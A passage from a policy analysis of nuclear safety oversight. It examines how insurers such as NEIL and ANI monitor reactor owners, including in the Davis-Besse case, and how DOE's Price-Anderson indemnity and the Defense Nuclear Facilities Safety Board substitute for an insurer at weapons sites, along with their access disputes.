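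Afterwards INPO listed the causes, including an excessive focus on production and weak independent oversight, and resolved to "better detect the symptoms". It had every plant's managers discuss the case, and in 2003 it began sending specialist teams to look for this kind of leak.

The public record does not appear to show what the insurers had seen, including whether ANI's inspectors knew of the leak. If the policy at Davis-Besse matched the one at South Texas, NEIL's engineers could have asked to see the lid, but it is unclear whether they did.

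NEIL had less reason to look for slow damage because its policy covered only sudden and unforeseeable events and excluded any condition that develops over time. It would not expect to pay for a lid that had corroded for years. But NEIL did have reason to fear the lid bursting, which could have led to an enormous claim.

Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years. Insurance Journal (2007) put the cost of repairs and replacement electricity at $600 million, more than a hundred times the record $5.45 million fine that FirstEnergy paid. FirstEnergy asked NEIL for $200 million, NEIL disputed the claim, and the two went to arbitration.

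To win, FirstEnergy had to show that the damage was sudden. Its consultant, Exponent, argued that most of the hole could have formed within weeks in late 2001. This contradicted FirstEnergy's own investigation, which had found that the leak had lasted for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse Report* (2007), a letter to NEIL, cited a photograph from April 2000 showing reddish acid deposits already flowing down the outside of the lid. It added that other reactors had leaked acid without comparable damage.

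NEIL saw that if Exponent's theory was right and a lid could corrode that fast, any owner's reactor could pass one inspection and be in serious danger before the next. It raised this concern in a letter to FirstEnergy in February 2007. *Final on the NEIL CR* (Smith, 2007), an email between NRC staff, includes FirstEnergy's record of the letter, in which NEIL warned that the NRC's inspection rules might need to be reviewed. FirstEnergy concluded that they did not, because the NRC already knew how fast such cracks could grow and the plant's new lid used a different material.

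FirstEnergy had received Exponent's report in December but had not told the NRC. The NRC said its inspectors at the plant learned of the report on the day NEIL's letter arrived, when FirstEnergy was about to log the concern. The NRC demanded an explanation but, as Claims Journal (2007) reported, did not fine FirstEnergy for the delay.

In *Response to Demand for Information* (Hagan, 2007), FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary maintained that a properly run acid-control programme would have found the leak before the refuelling stop in 2000. This came close to admitting that the damage was foreseeable. FirstEnergy dropped its insurance claim in December 2007.

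The other owners would have shared the $200 million cost, and their mutual did not do a fellow member the favour of paying it. NEIL also told FirstEnergy about a possible danger when it could have treated the report only as a document in the dispute. But this happened after workers had found the hole. FirstEnergy had for years risked a ruinous shutdown that insurance might not cover, and it still neglected the lid. An insurer's surcharge of tens of thousands of dollars would probably not have changed that, but an inspector who insisted on seeing the bare metal might have.

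### Whether owners make good monitors

In theory, a mutual should monitor better than an ordinary insurer because its members understand the technology and it has no outside shareholders to satisfy. Members save money when there are fewer accidents and share the cost when a careless member has one. Like ANI, NEIL has no competitor that could win customers with laxer standards. Trout proposes a single specialised insurer for AI companies, ideally a mutual.

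American plants improved after owners began inspecting one another. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses had fallen to a seventh of their earlier level. Taylor and Wolak cite a statistical study that found the risk of an unplanned outage fell most at the plants that had been worst before Three Mile Island. This is consistent with peers putting pressure on the worst plants, although those plants also had the most room to improve.

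INPO does not deserve all the credit for the improvement, because the NRC changed its oversight in the same years, larger companies bought up plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. Most of the performance measures also track reliability, which makes money for the owner. They are less informative about rare dangers that do not interrupt production, such as a slowly corroding reactor lid.

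Secrecy is harder to judge because it serves a purpose. INPO at first sent its evaluations to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of these reports and concluded from their tactful wording that INPO was "pulling their punches" to protect nervous chief executives. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and its chief executive later said this had made discussions more candid. Plants may show their reports to the NRC, and INPO must make sure the agency learns of any defect that owners are legally required to report. The public still cannot check whether the ratings are deserved. Taylor and Wolak cite several commentators who say the NRC leaves much of its oversight to INPO, so a lenient rating could mislead the regulator too.

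The owners also control the inspectors. INPO's founders considered a board of outsiders but feared that the industry would not accept its authority. In 2007 all 14 directors were chief executives or presidents of member companies. NEIL's policy describes the relationship between insurer and member as cooperative, and offers a review by senior peers before a dispute goes to arbitration. These arrangements may help an inspector get honest answers, but they could also make the inspector reluctant to demand an expensive shutdown from a colleague.

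Owners have less reason to be lenient with one another when they fear that one accident could close all their reactors. Taylor and Wolak contrast reactors with banks, which have less to fear from a rival's recklessness because the public cannot do without them. They also warn that this fear may not be enough when electricity is scarce. A reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run, and in the summer of 2011 the price of a megawatt-hour in Texas reached $3,000. An owner who shut down for an inspection on such a day would lose a great deal of money, while one who kept running would share the risk with the other owners.

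## Department of Energy contractors: liability without an insurer

Unlike a commercial reactor owner, a contractor that runs a nuclear site for the Department of Energy (DOE) pays no insurance premium, does not share the cost of other operators' accidents, and does not have to satisfy an insurer before starting work.

### The terms of the indemnity

The Price-Anderson Act limits how much courts can award after a nuclear accident in work done for DOE. DOE pays everything up to that limit, including legal costs it has approved. The limit for an accident inside the United States was $13.7 billion when DOE reported to Congress in January 2023. That November the Department of Energy (2023) raised it 21 percent for inflation, to $16.592 billion. If a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the president has 90 days to send Congress a plan for compensating the victims in full.

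Congress has changed other terms since the report. DOE's power to indemnify new contracts would have expired at the end of 2025, but a spending law of March 2024 extended it to 31 December 2065. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024), the same law raised the cover for accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion. DOE had asked for that increase.

The indemnity covers anyone who may be liable, whether or not they have a contract with DOE. At the original hearings in 1957, senators discussed a hypothetical airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor, and the government would pay even the airline's liabilities. Victims don't need to work out which of many companies to sue, because the money comes from one source. The main exclusions are workers' compensation claims, acts of war, and damage to property directly involved in the accident, but the indemnity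 does cover sabotage and terrorism.

Federal agencies normally cannot promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated. The Act waives this rule, so DOE can commit to paying $16.6 billion without setting any of it aside. This protects victims from a delay in Congress, but it also makes the risk easy to overlook, whereas a premium would appear in the budget every year.

The indemnity has been mandatory since 1988. Before then, DOE officials decided contract by contract whether to grant it, and normally did so only if an accident could do at least $60 million of damage. According to the Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021), officials often found this decision politically difficult, and if they underestimated the possible damage, the contractor and the public could be left unprotected. New Mexico raised the problem in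 the early 1980s over a planned underground store for nuclear waste. DOE said it intended to indemnify whoever ran the store but could not legally promise to do so.

The law now covers every DOE contract that carries any risk of liability to the public, even if the contract omits the indemnity clause. Where this indemnity applies, DOE cannot substitute another kind, such as the one available for hazardous defence work under Public Law 85-804.

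### Gross negligence and wilful misconduct

DOE pays for a nuclear accident even if the contractor caused it through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Its *Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act*, submitted in March 1999, explains that DOE also generally reimburses contractors for non-nuclear claims, but not if their managers acted in bad faith, committed wilful misconduct or failed to use prudent business judgment. A contractor whose managers knowingly ignored a hazard might therefore have to pay for an ordinary fire but not for a release of plutonium.

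Congress has twice considered changing this. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study written for the contractors' group, recounts that before the 1988 renewal Congress declined to exclude gross negligence and wilful misconduct from the indemnity. It gave DOE the power to fine contractors instead. The House of Representatives tried again during the next renewal, but the final 2005 law left the proposal out.

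Contractors object that "gross negligence" is too vague a term to risk their companies on. They say they would have to assume they had no cover at all, and would stop working for DOE. Their worry is reasonable, because a court would judge their conduct after a disaster, when an ordinary mistake can look reckless.

DOE could pay victims in full and still recover some of the money from a contractor that had behaved recklessly, but Congress rejected that arrangement too. Congress could have capped the recovery at, say, a few years of the contractor's fees, which would have given managers something to lose without threatening to bankrupt the company.

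### A payer that cannot underwrite

With no policy to price, no underwriter needs to visit a contractor's site, question its managers or compare its record with those of similar plants.

Because the indemnity is mandatory, DOE cannot act as an underwriter either. Once it awards a contract with nuclear risk, it cannot refuse to cover the contractor, charge more for a badly run site, or make coverage conditional on repairs. Even under the old discretionary system, officials looked at how much damage an accident could do, so a contractor doing dangerous work would have qualified more easily than one doing safe work, even if it was less careful.

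DOE can still choose its contractors, inspect and fine them, cut their fees and end their contracts. Choosing well could achieve much of what an underwriter does. But the officials who choose also need the work done, and they do not lose their own money if they misjudge a contractor.

### Whether there was an insurer to lose

Most Department of Energy (DOE) sites seem to have had no insurer willing to cover them, so DOE probably had no insurer's inspections to lose there. DOE believes that American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that covers commercial reactors, is the only American seller of nuclear liability insurance. DOE quotes ANI as saying in 2021 that it had "routinely declined" to cover DOE contractors. ANI told Congress something similar in 2001.

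ANI pointed to the massive litigation DOE had faced over troubled operations and environmental clean-up. It was also wary of sites that mixed civilian and defence work, and of contamination from earlier decades, some of it still undiscovered.

Old contamination is a particular problem for a liability insurer because radiation can cause illness decades after exposure. Suppose a plant released radioactive material in 1955 and again in 2025, and a neighbour develops cancer in 2040. An insurer that covered only the later release might still have to pay, because it could be impossible to show which release caused the cancer. DOE faces a similar difficulty when it leases parts of old sites to private businesses. It generally presumes that any nuclear accident near the old material came from that material, so its indemnity covers the tenant.

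ANI's refusals suggest that the government did not push an insurer out of these sites, but they do not prove that insurance was impossible. ANI's statements in 1998 and 2021 reached DOE through the contractors' group, which wants to keep the indemnity. ANI was also unlikely to sell policies to contractors that already had far more coverage at no charge. Congress has never tested what insurers would offer if DOE contractors, like commercial reactor owners, had to buy insurance.

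A large commercial reactor is not allowed to run without financial protection, but when ANI declined to cover a DOE site, the work went ahead anyway.

ANI was more open to insuring new facilities, which might have no old contamination to complicate a claim. It said it would consider each one separately but could not guarantee coverage or say how much it would offer. If DOE has lost an insurer's inspections by self-insuring, it has most likely lost them at these newer plants.

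### The 1998 estimate

In a January 1998 letter, ANI said it would consider insuring Department of Energy (DOE) sites for up to $200 million each, the most it could then offer at any one facility, for a yearly premium of $500,000 to $2 million. DOE multiplied this premium by its roughly 60 prime contractors, the companies and universities that hold contracts directly with it. The contractors' group later extended the estimate to cover the 28 years between a large legal settlement in 1989 and another in 2017.

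| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium for one contractor | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Yearly premiums for 60 contractors | $30 million | $120 million |
| Premiums over 28 years | $840 million | $3.36 billion |

*These figures leave out subcontractors' premiums and inflation.*

The yearly premium would have been 0.25 to 1 percent of the sum insured. DOE called this "astronomically high", but it was not unusual for nuclear insurance. An average commercial reactor site now pays about 0.3 percent.

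DOE also objected that each policy would equal only about 2 percent of the indemnity, then $9.43 billion. This is a good reason not to rely on insurance alone to compensate victims, but a weaker reason to have no insurer, because ANI sends inspectors to commercial reactors even though its policy there provides only about 3 percent of the money available after an accident. DOE could have kept its indemnity for larger losses and put a $200 million policy beneath it.

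The letter also indicates how ANI would have monitored the sites. Before offering any policy, ANI would have wanted "a careful engineering evaluation" and DOE's agreement to carry out its recommendations. The premium would have depended partly on the type of facility, its location and the nuclear material it handled. It would also have reflected the managers' qualifications, the quality of the safety programmes and the site's operating history, all of which a contractor can influence.

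The requirement for DOE's agreement could have been especially useful because DOE owns most of these sites and pays for the work. A contractor may be unable to replace an old ventilation system unless DOE provides the money, so an inspector who could influence only the contractor could spend years recommending a repair the contractor cannot afford.

However, ANI would not have covered the cost of cleaning up the site and the surrounding environment, damage to the insured plant, or any harm caused by making, handling or using nuclear weapons. At a weapons plant, the last exclusion could have left much of the danger outside the policy, giving ANI no financial reason to inspect the most sensitive work.

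### What the premiums might have bought

DOE argues that self-insurance is cheaper because it has paid less in claims than it would have spent on premiums. Its two largest settlements concerned plants that had worked on nuclear weapons. People living near Fernald, a uranium plant in Ohio, sued over emotional distress and lost property value, and DOE settled for $78 million in 1989. Landowners near Rocky Flats, a weapons plant outside Denver, later settled for $375 million. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group compares the combined $453 million with the $840 million to $3.36 billion that insurance might have cost over the same period.

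DOE also paid $20 million to settle a second Fernald case, brought by workers and frequent visitors, and settled claims from people living near Hanford, a plutonium site in Washington state. In 2019 a subcontractor of Los Alamos National Laboratory accidentally broke open a sealed capsule of radioactive caesium at the University of Washington. More than 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move out, and the accident cost about $150 million. Adding the accident and the second Fernald settlement brings the total to $623 million, which is still below the low estimate for premiums.

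But this comparison treats an insurer's inspections as worthless. It also counts the whole premium as lost, whereas ANI holds about 75 percent of a commercial reactor's premium in reserve and eventually refunds what it does not spend on claims. If ANI had offered DOE contractors the same terms, the additional cost would have been only the other 25 percent, or $7.5 million to $30 million a year for the whole of DOE, plus the investment income that the insurers keep.

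If a third of this 25 percent went on inspections and an engineer cost $250,000 a year, including travel and support, DOE's contractors would have paid for 10 to 40 engineers. Each contractor would have received two to eight months of an engineer's time every year. That is much more than an occasional visit, although some contractors ran very large sites.

The two big settlements averaged about $16 million a year over the 28 years. At the low estimate of $7.5 million a year, the insurer would have had to prevent nearly half of such losses to justify its cost. At the high estimate of $30 million a year, it would have cost more than it saved even if it had prevented them all. Judged only by the claims DOE has paid, self-insurance was probably cheaper.

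A history of claims is weak evidence about rare disasters, however. Suppose each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident somewhere in the DOE system that does $10 billion of harm. This adds $10 million a year to the expected loss, but there is a 97 percent chance that 28 years will pass without such an accident. DOE's figures would look almost the same whether or not it faced this risk. The figures also leave out the cost of cleaning up DOE's own sites. Precautions against leaks could reduce that cost, even though neither ANI nor the indemnity would have covered it.

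The 1998 proposal also had a flaw in that DOE expected to reimburse contractors' premiums as a normal cost of the contract. A contractor with a bad inspection report would have passed the surcharge on to DOE and would have had no more reason to improve than a firm that pays a flat premium.

DOE could have avoided this by reimbursing only the average premium for each type of site. If the average was $1 million and ANI charged one contractor $1.3 million, that contractor would have had to pay the extra $300,000 itself. Fixed-price contracts, which DOE was starting to use more in the 1990s, would have had a similar effect because the contractor keeps whatever it saves. Under DOE's usual contracts, an insurer would have influenced safety mainly by informing DOE and by insisting on its recommendations.

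### Whether the indemnity attracts better contractors

Besides citing cost, DOE argues that competent companies and universities would refuse nuclear work without the indemnity. Universities say they cannot risk their endowments, and a large engineering firm that earns only a little from DOE has no reason to endanger the whole company for that work.

Contractors have an obvious interest in saying this, but their behavior also provides some evidence. DOE's authority to offer the indemnity lapsed for about a year from August 1987. During the lapse, DOE extended five expiring contracts with a weaker indemnity under Public Law 85-804, but at least one major contractor refused a project on those terms. So some contractors will accept less protection than the Price-Anderson Act gives them, though the lapse does not show how many would work with no protection.

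The contractors' group warns that without the indemnity, DOE would have to use its own employees or hire "judgment-proof" firms, which have few assets and might well be less competent. If federal employees did the work, victims could also find it harder to recover money, because the law restricts claims against the government for its employees' mistakes.

This is a strong argument for offering contractors some protection, but it does not show that the protection must be unlimited, free and unconditional. A wealthy company normally has more to lose in court than a judgment-proof one, but that advantage disappears once DOE has promised to pay. The wealthy company may still be more skilled and more worried about its reputation, and DOE has to rely on those qualities.

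DOE goes further and says that the indemnity itself makes contractors more committed to safety, partly because every indemnified contractor must obey DOE's nuclear safety rules and can be fined for breaking them. But the rules and fines would presumably work just as well if the contractor also had to bear part of a loss.

The contractors' group says there is "no evidence" that protection from liability has made anyone careless. That may be true, but such evidence would be hard to find. Since 1988 DOE has had to indemnify every contractor whose work carries a nuclear risk, so researchers have no comparable group without the indemnity.

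### What the critics say

Before writing its 2023 report, DOE asked the public whether the indemnity should continue. Eleven organisations and individuals commented, most of them from the nuclear industry, related industries or DOE's own contractors. Most wanted to keep the indemnity, and some wanted to extend it.

Critics called the Price-Anderson Act "corporate welfare" that hides the true cost of nuclear energy and disadvantages renewable power. DOE replied that its contractors do not compete in the energy market, because they do work that Congress has told the department to do. It added that it would reimburse many of their insurance costs and losses even without the indemnity. This reply answers the charge that the indemnity distorts the energy market, at least for weapons work and clean-up. It does not address moral hazard, since reimbursing a contractor's losses by another route would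 also weaken its incentive to avoid them.

Other critics thought the money would run out after a major accident. They pointed to the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which they said cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public alone exceeded $90 billion, more than five times DOE's current limit. DOE replied to the critics that Congress has a procedure for larger losses, and that an imperfect plan is better than none.

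Critics also said that the industry harms people's health and the environment while carrying too little insurance, and they were particularly concerned about communities near nuclear sites. DOE answered that the Act helps these communities by making compensation faster and more certain. That is probably true after an accident, but residents would presumably prefer that the accident be prevented. Neither DOE's summary of the comments nor its reply mentions the lack of inspections by an insurer.

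Official reviewers outside DOE have generally favoured keeping the indemnity. GAO supported renewing it before the 1988 law, according to Brown, as did five congressional committees. By then the government had paid only about $1.5 million in claims over three decades, which a House committee calculated was about a thousandth of one percent of the $124 billion DOE and its predecessors had spent on contracts. The first Fernald settlement, a year after the 1988 law, was 52 times as large as all the earlier payments. It concerned work under way since the 1950s, so the low total had been a poor measure of the losses already building up.

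### New reactors under DOE authority

Insurance has become a more pressing question because private companies are now building reactors under DOE's authority. DOE revised its approval process in 2025 to make it faster. According to DOE, its Reactor Pilot Program has selected 11 projects, three of which had completed a final safety analysis by May 2026.

The U.S. Senate's draft *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Deployment Act of 2026* (2026) would let DOE authorise and regulate commercial nuclear facilities on federal land or for federal purposes, such as selling electricity to a federal power agency. The facilities would come under the same indemnity rules as DOE's contractors.

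The bill would also create a programme for testing new reactors, in which companies would pay the full cost of building, running and dismantling them. DOE could ask these companies for insurance or another financial guarantee, but only to make sure they met their obligations to DOE, such as restoring the site. DOE would not have to ask for insurance against harm to the public.

Unlike the old weapons plants, these would be new facilities, which ANI has said it is willing to consider. An NRC licence would require their owners to buy liability insurance. The amount might be small, though, because a reactor producing less than 100 megawatts of electricity needs at most $74 million of cover under the NRC's current rules. With less at stake than at a large reactor, an insurer would have less reason to pay for thorough inspections.

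## Government inspectors in place of an insurer at nuclear weapons sites

The Department of Energy (DOE) pays for nuclear accidents at its contractors' sites, sets the contractors' production targets and writes most of their safety rules. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson 2026), a presentation by a DOE official, quotes the law's description of the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of the defence nuclear facilities. With no insurer present, an office inside DOE and a small federal board outside it do most of the inspecting.

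### The department's own inspectors

DOE's field offices supervise contractors day to day. The Office of Enterprise Assessments, which DOE set up in 2014, checks both the contractors and the field offices. It reports to the department's leaders, not to the managers who run the sites. Its teams watch work, question staff and read a site's safety documents. DOE publishes most of their nuclear safety reports. When a team finds a serious failing, the site's managers must write a plan to correct it.

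The office also investigates violations of safety rules. Many cases begin with a report from the contractor, because DOE can reduce or drop a fine for a company that finds its own mistake and fixes it quickly.

When Congress let DOE fine its contractors in 1988, it capped the fines at $100,000 per violation per day. Inflation adjustments have since raised the cap above $200,000, though a non-profit contractor's fines cannot exceed its yearly fee. At weapons sites the office can only recommend a fine, and the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that builds and maintains nuclear weapons, decides whether to impose it.

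Fines this large could change a contractor's behaviour. At $200,000 a day, the fine for a single violation could reach $3 million in 15 days, which is the cost of the precaution in the first section's example. But DOE can fine a contractor only for breaking a rule, whereas an insurer can charge more for a plant that follows every rule but seems badly run. The NNSA also needs the offending contractor's work.

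Being inside DOE gives the office access that an outsider might not get. In August 2025 the deputy energy secretary asked for a 120-day study of how DOE makes plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The government wants at least 80 pits a year, and much of the work is secret. But the office wrote its report for the same leaders who want more pits. The outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), asked for a copy by February 2026. DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July that DOE had finished the report but had not handed it over.

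DOE can also exempt its sites from its own rules. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, the NNSA approved two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements. When the board asked for the technical reviews behind the exemptions, the NNSA refused, saying the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes". The exemptions may be sound, but the board cannot check the NNSA's reasoning without those reviews.

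In August 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) rewrote many of its directives for laboratories, plants and other sites. Its *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presents this as modernisation. In November, members of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked DOE's acting inspector general to examine the initiative, called Project Velocity, which had revised 46 directives and cancelled four. They wanted to know whether contractors had drafted any of the new language.

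DOE says it is moving from checking procedures to judging performance. The senators fear the department is abolishing the standard reports of accidents and injuries, which would leave inspectors with fewer early signs of trouble. A good safety record is also weak evidence about the risk of a rare accident.

### An outside board without enforcement powers

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because it no longer trusted the Department of Energy to oversee its own safety. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that weapons production had taken priority over safety because of the urgency of the Cold War, and that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl renewed attention to safety.

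The board has seats for five nuclear safety experts. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. About 110 people work for the board, roughly 65 percent of them in technical jobs. They oversee some 100 defence nuclear facilities at 10 active DOE sites.

Resident inspectors at five of the sites, including Pantex, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Hanford in Washington state, watch daily operations and write weekly reports. Engineers based elsewhere write monthly reports on the other five sites. The board publishes all of these reports, whereas outsiders cannot read the assessments that the industry's own institute makes of commercial reactors.

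By law, DOE and its contractors must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the places, people and information it considers necessary. The board can also hold public hearings, subpoena witnesses and require DOE to report on a particular problem. Since 2023 it has had a formal programme for safety complaints, many of which come from workers at the sites.

The board's strongest tool is the formal recommendation, which it publishes for public comment. The energy secretary must answer in writing, then either write and carry out a plan to follow the recommendation or report its rejection to Congress.

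The board cannot write rules, fine anyone or order a plant to stop work. Its influence depends on the embarrassment that a public, well-argued warning can cause. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) puts similar pressure on reactor owners, but it embarrasses chief executives in private.

### Falling ceilings at Pantex

In 2019, the board issued a formal recommendation to press for repairs at Pantex. It concerned "uncontrolled hazard scenarios", meaning possible accidents that the plant had no adequate safeguard against. In the buildings where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, for example, debris from an old ceiling could have fallen on a weapon and set off an explosion.

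DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) reports that the NNSA has since replaced ceilings in these buildings and added safeguards against an accidental detonation of the high explosives in several types of weapon. The board closed the recommendation in January 2025, nearly six years after issuing it, but listed unresolved problems with one weapon, the B61 bomb.

This account comes from a budget request, so the board had a reason to take credit, and it gives no estimate of how likely such an explosion was. But the board got the ceilings replaced without being able to impose a surcharge. These repairs to the buildings themselves probably cost far more than the surcharges of tens of thousands of dollars with which American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) tries to influence reactor owners.

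The board has also caught problems early. In 2024 it warned DOE that cast-iron fittings in new fire sprinkler systems at Pantex could break in an earthquake. It had raised a similar concern at Los Alamos in 2016, and this time it asked DOE to warn every site, which DOE did in January 2025. The board's staff then reviewed specifications for other projects, and their questions led the NNSA to find the same fittings in the design of a plutonium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. The contractors removed the fittings from the design before anyone had installed them.

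An insurer covering many sites could have made the same connection. Making such connections is one of the main things an outside inspector can offer a contractor that sees only its own plant. But eight years passed between the first warning and the second, which suggests that DOE was slow to learn from the first.

The board had less success with the buildings at Savannah River that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in weapons. DOE rejected a recommendation about their safety that the board also made in 2019. The board remained worried that an accident such as a fire after an earthquake could expose people working nearby to large doses of radiation. In October 2023 it told DOE to report every year on its progress on safety improvements. DOE missed the report due in April 2026, and the board could do little except tell Congress.

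### The attempt to bring in outside regulators

In the 1990s DOE considered giving its sites a regulator with real power. A DOE-appointed advisory committee recommended in December 1995 that outside agencies regulate nearly every aspect of safety at the department's nuclear sites. A year later the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, chose the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as the regulator.

The NRC and DOE then tested the idea at three facilities: Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee that processes rare radioactive materials, and a storage pool for used reactor fuel at Savannah River. NRC staff inspected each one as if it had applied for a licence and worked out what the facility would have to change. They had no enforcement power during the trial.

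The NRC concluded that it could regulate facilities like these with few changes to the buildings or the way people worked. But DOE thought, based on the same inspections, that if so little needed to change, the safety benefit would hardly justify the cost of a new regulator. There were also awkward legal questions, such as whether the licence should go to DOE, which owned the sites, or to the contractors who ran them.

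DOE dropped the plan in 1999 under a new secretary, Bill Richardson, and Congress never passed the law that a general transfer would have required. The safety board had also opposed putting defence sites under the NRC. The board had an interest in the outcome, because an NRC with full powers would have left it with much less to do.

Both readings of the trial have some merit. A site that passes its first inspection may still need a regulator to notice when standards slip. But none of the three sites assembled weapons or made plutonium pits, so the trial showed little about how well the NRC would have regulated the most dangerous and secret work.

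The change might also have given insurers a role, at least at newer sites, because an NRC licence can require its holder to buy liability insurance.

### The dispute over access

Because oversight did not move to the NRC, the board remained the only federal agency independently overseeing safety at defence nuclear sites. Its work depends on seeing documents and attending meetings, and in May 2018 DOE restricted both through its internal Order 140.1. The order let DOE, rather than the board, decide what the board needed to see. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that some of these restrictions had no basis in the law and went against long-standing practice.

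Congress sided with the board. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, it limited refusals to cases where the person asking lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for their duties. The act also made clear that the board could see internal discussions and drafts, provided it did not publish them. DOE replaced the order in June 2020.

The replacement left some disagreements open, and GAO urged the two agencies to put their arrangements in writing. ExchangeMonitor's *Deal makes clear DOE to fully cooperate with DNFSB* reports that in the agreement that followed in February 2022, DOE promised to "fully cooperate" and to restrict access only in limited cases. The arrangement seemed to work for a while. DNFSB (2025) told Congress in July that DOE had not refused it any information in the previous six months.

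By early 2026 the dispute had started again. The NNSA removed the board's staff from a regular safety call with its sites and cut off their access to databases in Nevada. On 10 March two senior officials sent DOE's field offices a memorandum telling them to refer any request they thought might exceed the board's authority to headquarters and the lawyers instead of answering it.

According to the memorandum, the board is an advisory body that has sometimes exceeded its remit. The law does exclude the safety of the weapons themselves from that remit, along with sites that are not defence nuclear facilities. DOE also wants to protect the confidential discussions of the president and the secretary, so it told its staff not to share drafts of safety rules.

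DNFSB (2026) answered these points in an April letter to the energy secretary. The clause excluding weapon safety also gives the board any information about weapons that it needs for its other work, but the memorandum omits that part. The board's case on drafts looks even stronger, because Congress had settled that question in its favour only six years earlier. DOE has a better argument about facilities outside the board's remit, but even there it blacked out parts of reports that the board said it needed to judge the safety of the facilities it does oversee.

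One refusal affected Pantex. The board's staff wanted to examine the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear weapons, because a stray current could be dangerous. They asked for 33 documents and met twice with the NNSA and its contractors. On 11 March, the day after the memorandum's date, the NNSA paused its help while it considered whether the board had authority over the subject. By July it had not answered, and the board had been unable to carry out the review.

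In its July report, the board counted eight explicit refusals in the first half of 2026 and called its difficulties with access "the most significant in its history". The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns on nuclear weapons issues, writes that the board's staff consider the refusals worse than those of 2018. The board has at least been able to complain in public. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026), a regular site report, records a meeting with the field office's lawyer about the refusals. The dispute was still going on in November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) described the board's trouble in Nevada.

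### A board with one member

The board was in a poor position to resist because it had almost no members. It last had all five members in 2017. It needs three for a quorum, which it lacked from October 2023 to July 2024 and lost again in January 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left in October 2025. That left only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027. She alone signed the board's July 2026 report to Congress.

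According to GAO, once the board has gone a year without a quorum, it can offer little more than non-binding advice. It can no longer hold hearings or issue the formal recommendations that oblige the secretary to respond. The board reached that point in January 2026, so until new members arrive it cannot issue the kind of recommendation that led to new ceilings at Pantex. Exchange Monitor reported that Summers had let senior staff keep issuing reporting requirements to DOE, but in 2026 DOE missed many of those deadlines.

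DOE officials told GAO in 2025 that the state of the board did not affect their daily dealings with it. But in its April 2026 letter, the board complained that some DOE officials were citing its lack of a quorum as a reason for not replying.

Only the president, who is also in charge of DOE, can nominate new members. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), a briefing by critics of the administration, blamed the White House in November for not nominating enough people. But the problem is older than this administration. The two members who spoke to GAO had each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A five-year term starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty, so Lee had already lost nearly two years of hers.

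Money has been less of a problem. The board spent $42.6 million in fiscal 2025. Congress gave it $42 million for 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026), and the administration asked for $45 million for 2027. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB would again receive $42 million under House Apps bill* (2026) reports that a House committee preferred to keep the board's funding at $42 million.

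Outside reviews in 2018 also found the board's members so divided that the agency had become less effective and its staff demoralised. In the annual survey of federal employees, the agency scored about 39 out of 100 for engagement and satisfaction in 2017, but had recovered to 70 by 2024.

### Compared with an insurer

Government inspectors can examine work that an insurer probably would not. ANI's 1998 offer excluded harm from nuclear weapons work, so the ceilings at Pantex would not have been its concern. The board's engineers have the clearances to inspect such work, and no policy limit caps the damage they care about.

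Government inspectors also do not have to earn a profit. The board alone has about 70 technical staff, compared with the 10 to 40 engineers that ANI's premiums might have paid for, and Enterprise Assessments has its own teams. The lack of an insurer has therefore probably not left DOE's sites short of inspectors.

These inspectors cannot make their findings cost anyone money, although Enterprise Assessments can start the process that leads to a fine. The board's members and staff risk only their reputations if they miss a hazard, and a contractor pays nothing extra while it ignores their advice. But a surcharge does not guarantee quick action. The Tennessee Valley Authority paid one and left an ANI recommendation open for longer than the Pantex repairs took.

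A bigger difference, shown by the refusals of 2026, is that DOE can deny the board access and carry on working, despite the board's broad formal right of access. A commercial reactor owner that kept its insurer's inspectors out would risk losing the cover it needs to operate. When DOE refuses, the board's remedy is to write to Congress, which took more than a year to act on Order 140.1.

Government inspectors also depend on yearly funding. When the money for fiscal 2026 lapsed, DOE sent home most of the NNSA's federal staff while its contractors kept running nuclear operations. DNFSB (2026) told the secretary that this had not happened before in recent history. The board's own staff kept monitoring the operations. A private insurer would also have kept its inspectors, because its income comes from premiums.

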